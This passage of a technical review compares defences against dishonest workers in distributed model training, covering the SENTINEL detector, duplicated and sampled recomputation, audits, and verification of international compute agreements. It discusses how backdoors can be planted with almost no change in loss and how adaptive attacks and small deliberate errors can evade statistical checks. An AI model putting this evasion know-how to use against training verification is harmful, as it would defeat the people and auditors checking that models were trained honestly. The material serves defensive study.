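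Larger runs gave mixed results. When 176 workers trained a four-billion-parameter model under a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL detected 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, only 37.5% of the workers it flagged for sending old activations were dishonest. It also detected none of the workers that added random noise to that model's activations, though the final loss was only 3.74.

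The guarantee requires honest workers to be in the majority at every stage. The paper shows that random placement achieves this with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers is at most

dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. With 16 stages, eight workers per stage and ε = 1%, this number is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing for a run the size of the main experiment. With 16 workers per stage, it allows five attackers out of 256. The formula is cautious and real placements would usually do better, but the experiments did not test them because they fixed the share of attackers at each stage.

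### Does detection make repetition unnecessary?

*SENTINEL* argues against checking every worker with a duplicate because this would halve training speed. It illustrates this with 6,483 tokens per second for duplicated work and 12,966 for SENTINEL, though this comparison is conceptual and does not come from measuring two rival systems. At the cloud prices quoted in the paper, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker in a run with four billion parameters.

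The objection is even stronger if attackers collude. With up to five colluders, even a server that can recompute disputed results needs six copies of each result, which would cut the speed to about a sixth.

Against attacks that only disrupt training, SENTINEL seems a better choice than repetition, because the attacks that escape it do limited harm to the loss. That limit doesn't rule out backdoors, since Ersoy and colleagues planted one that hardly changed the validation loss. The SENTINEL paper leaves backdoors out of its scope, and neither study tested SENTINEL against this one. SENTINEL did catch every attacker in an adaptive attack that imitated the verifier's running averages. But that attack would have doubled the loss, so the result is little evidence that SENTINEL would catch a backdoor that hardly changes it.

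Repeating a random sample of the work would take less computation than duplicating all of it. The paper rejects sampling because some attacks can ruin a run within a few steps. But such attacks are easy to notice, and an operator who keeps saved copies of the model can restore one. Sampling is less effective against a backdoor that takes only a few false steps to plant.

### Disputes, audits and agreements

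Exact agreement between honest machines is useful when a client pays several providers for the same computation and their results differ. With exact agreement, Arun and colleagues' referee needs only one honest provider, whereas allowing a tolerance may require an honest majority. A bound on the model's error would not be enough, because a provider could do less work than the client paid for and still deliver a model within the bound. Srivastava and colleagues list under-training, planted data and backdoors among the reasons to check a paid trainer.

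For most audits, a verified tolerance is enough. An auditor typically wants to know whether a developer used the declared data and settings, and departing from them usually changes the result far more than rounding does. For instance, if a developer replaces one example in a batch of 1,000, the average gradient changes by roughly a thousandth of the length of a typical example's gradient. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are normally much smaller. The auditor needs exact agreement only to rule out deliberate changes as small as rounding errors.

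Agreements between rival states to limit AI training need a mixture of exact and statistical methods. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system for checking compliance that could be added to existing data centres. Devices on the network record fingerprints of the traffic, and the other side later picks random pieces of the recorded work to be recomputed. A working draft of the same proposal, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets the aim that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

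Enforcing a limit on large training runs does not require checking a whole run. If an inspector makes 3,000 random checks and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the recorded work was false, however much work there was. In a fleet of 200,000 processors, 0.1% is the work of 200. That may be too little to matter for such a limit, but a backdoor could need far less.

Each sampled piece, however, should match exactly, for two reasons given in the draft. If the output may vary slightly, a state could smuggle information out of the data centre by hiding it in the variations, and honest recomputations on different processors would also lead to disputes. The developer would therefore have to record whatever affects rounding, such as the batch size and the order of additions, so that other hardware could repeat the arithmetic exactly.

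The draft expects the system to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Arun and colleagues' fixed-order library added at least 67% to training time in their tests, so using it for every training step would be hard to fit within that budget. Replaying only a sample takes much less computation. No form of recomputation helps against a data centre that the inspectors don't know about, which the draft leaves to other measures.

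### Faults, backdoors and private data

Exact comparison is also the simplest way to find faulty hardware. One company owns the machines, which are often of the same type, so repeated runs on working machines can match in every bit with little overhead. Faults also aren't coordinated as attacks can be, so two runs are usually enough to reveal an error, and a third on another machine shows which of the two was wrong. The operator can repeat a small share of the steps, as Google did for Gemini, instead of protecting every update. A loose tolerance would miss many of the small faults that Ma and colleagues measured.

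A mismatch can come from deliberate cheating, a stray particle that flips a bit, or a bug in the checking program, and the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which. Within one company the cause rarely matters, because the remedy is to repeat the step and test the machine. It matters a great deal between rival states, because checking loses its deterrent effect if cheats can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but treating every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore recommends measuring the rate of false alarms before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on the steps of an investigation.

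The strongest reason to require an exact result at every step is to prevent backdoors. A model can meet any bound on accuracy or loss and still contain a backdoor, and limiting the error in each update prevents one only if the attacker cannot build it from many permitted errors. Verifying each update to within a very small tolerance, as 32-bit arithmetic allows, may be enough, but this has been tested only against particular attacks. Exact results do not protect against a backdoor in the training data.

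Federated learning can normally only bound the effect of poisoning, because members keep their records private and nobody else can repeat their work. Proofs of correct computation can rule out false arithmetic, but the server still needs robust averaging in case some records are bad.

### Questions for choosing a defence

An operator can work through the choice in this order:

1. **Can another machine have the same data?** If not, use robust averaging, with proofs of correct computation where they are affordable. Repetition is possible only if the answer is yes.
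2. **Could a small, deliberate change do serious harm without lowering accuracy?** If the only worry is that training might fail or the model might get somewhat worse, a statistical defence is enough. If the worry is a backdoor, continue with the questions below.
3. **Who controls the data, the seed and the order of the examples?** An exact defence reproduces whatever these lead to. If an attacker can influence them, secure them first.
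4. **Can honest machines return the same bits?** If they can, use a majority vote or a referee. If they can't, set the tolerance from measurements, and calculate how far the permitted errors could move the model if they all pointed the same way for the entire run.
5. **Must the server stop an error before it enters the model?** If it can go back to a saved copy or punish the cheat afterwards, random checks may be enough, provided that the cheating would have to affect a sizeable share of the work. An attack that needs only a few steps calls for a check at every step.
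6. **How many workers might collude?** Use 2f + 1 copies if the server can only compare reports, and f + 1 if it can also question the workers and recompute disputed results. If the same workers are dishonest throughout, the server can start with f + 1 copies and add more only after a disagreement.
7. **What would the same computation achieve elsewhere?** Compare the cost of the copies with that of larger batches or more training steps. If the workers' data are similar and a low loss is the only goal, robust averaging may make better use of the machines.
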